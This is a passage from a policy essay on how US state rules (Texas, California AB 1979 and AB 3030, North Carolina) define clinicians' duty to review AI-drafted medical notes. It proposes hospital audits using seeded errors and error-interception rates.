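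The law relies on the board's standards to define adequate review, but the standards describe the record rather than how to review it. The Texas Medical Board's *Section 163.1*, in a version current to March 2025, requires a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each visit, and lists contents such as the history, examination findings, diagnosis and plan. Its closest provision to a rule on checking drafts is that any pre-filled fields must contain current and accurate information. A doctor can sign a complete and legible note that contains the wrong dose. The standards also became less detailed in 2025, according to TMLT's *Revised TMB rules now in effect*.

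The Texas attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation of this vague duty and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one, and regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. Practitioners therefore risk a fine for inadequate review without being able to look up what counts as adequate.

### From using judgment to being able to use it

California's AB 1979 had its review requirement weakened as it moved through the legislature. In April 2026, the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on decision-support software, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). By July, it would have required them only to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise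 that judgment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

Between April and July, the bill's wording changed from what the reviewer does to what the reviewer could do. The change can be defended on practical grounds, because a hospital can give clinicians time, information and permission to disagree but can't observe whether they are using their judgment. The bill's author had cited the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy, as evidence that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1979* (2026).

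The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018, amended January 2026) makes the clinician responsible for ensuring that transcribed notes are accurate, particularly when dictation software or AI helped to produce them. It requires a result, but it applies to each note separately and does not specify how the clinician should ensure accuracy.

The table applies each rule to the hypothetical team that signs every draft and checks 10%.

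| Rule | What it requires | Could that team comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Software that people can oversee | Yes, because its duties are mainly the maker's |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Software intended to allow independent review | Yes, because the criterion applies to the product |
| California AB 3030 | A provider who has "read and reviewed" the message, if there is no disclaimer | Arguably, if a quick read counts as review |
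| California AB 1979 (July version) | Reasonable steps to preserve the ability to use judgment | Yes, if the hospital lets clinicians check and disagree |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review consistent with standards for records | Possibly, if the notes are complete |
| North Carolina's policy | Accurate notes | Only for notes without errors |

### Responsibility falls on the person who signs

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) cites this policy as background to AB 3030. The policy holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for harm that results. Physicians should be able to explain why they followed or departed from an AI recommendation.

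This policy is guidance for licensing boards and doesn't determine the outcome of lawsuits. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show more than an error in a signed note. The Medical Board of California describes the legal standard of care as the skill and care that reasonably careful and prudent physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. A doctor who signed a note listing a false aspirin allergy after reviewing it for ten seconds would have a weak defence. The defence would be much stronger if the doctor had also checked the allergy list and asked the patient.

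The standard is harder to apply if most doctors sign AI drafts after a glance. A doctor who did the same could argue that this was ordinary practice, and the patient could reply that it was neither careful nor prudent. Rules that leave "review" undefined don't help a court decide who is right.

One objection to making the signer responsible is that clinicians must answer for errors they had no fair chance to find. The hospital chooses the software, sets the length of the clinic and decides when to delete the recording, and the vendor decides whether the clinician can see the transcript. The software in the dictation study dropped "as needed" from an oxycodone instruction. If an AI scribe did the same and the hospital had deleted the recording, the physician might have only memory to check the note against.

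Even careful reviewers sign off on some errors. At the rates in the earlier example, a clinician who signs 4,000 notes a year would sign off on about 22 errors on the careful team and about 74 on the other. Both clinicians have failed many times if every error in a signed note counts as the signer's failure, but neither has failed if a signature is enough.

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. There is some support for this, since the Irvine clinicians edited notes more heavily when insurers or lawyers might examine them. But holding clinicians responsible doesn't give them more time or access to a deleted recording. It probably improves checking most when they have the means to check and lack only the motive.

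The other part of the reply is that an injured patient needs somebody to hold responsible. Without a responsible clinician, the patient might have to prove a defect in software whose workings the vendor keeps secret. This is a good reason for somebody to be liable, but it doesn't have to be the clinician alone. A hospital can also compensate the patient, and unlike the clinician, it can change the software or the timetable afterwards.

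Clinicians also take a risk when they reject the AI's advice. California's legislature passed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software and who is responsible when they don't. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed it on the same day he approved AB 1979. Clinicians there may have a right to use their own judgment without the extra protection the bill would have given them for disagreeing with the software. A nurse who expects trouble for overriding an alert has a reason to accept it, even if she has checked it and thinks it is wrong.

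### A rule that would separate the two teams

To distinguish thorough reviews from nominal ones, a rule would have to require evidence from the review itself. It could start by listing what the clinician must check and against which source. For a visit note, the clinician might have to check every dose, allergy and follow-up instruction against the recording or the patient's record, or with the patient. Texas could add such a list to its standards for records, and California could use one to define "reviewed".

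A list alone would probably fare no better than Sydney's flow chart, so the rule should also require measurement. The hospital would keep the draft, the signed version and the source for a random sample of outputs, and someone other than the original reviewer would count the missed errors, using methods like those described earlier. Keeping only a sample would limit the loss of privacy. A small test could distinguish the two teams in the example. If each were given 30 seeded errors, one would be expected to catch about 22 and the other about two, and the confidence intervals (56% to 86% and 2% to 21%) don't overlap. Most real teams will differ by much less, so distinguishing them would take a larger test.

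A fixed minimum interception rate would be a poor legal standard because the rate depends heavily on the mix of errors. It would be better to require hospitals to report both the serious errors left in signed documents and the interception rate for each type of error, and to investigate teams with poor results.

The duty should fall first on the hospital, because it controls most of the conditions for checking. If its figures showed a team was missing most errors, it would have to provide more time, change the display, limit the tool's use or stop using it. Clinicians would still be responsible for approving a draft when they had the time and source material to check it. The records behind those figures would also help clinicians who had checked properly to prove it, which a sign-off log can't do.

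This would cost money, and small hospitals might be unable to audit enough notes to learn much about any one team. They could pool results for the same product, or use AI drafts only where an error would do little harm. A regulator could also begin with the most dangerous uses, such as medication instructions, and leave appointment reminders alone.
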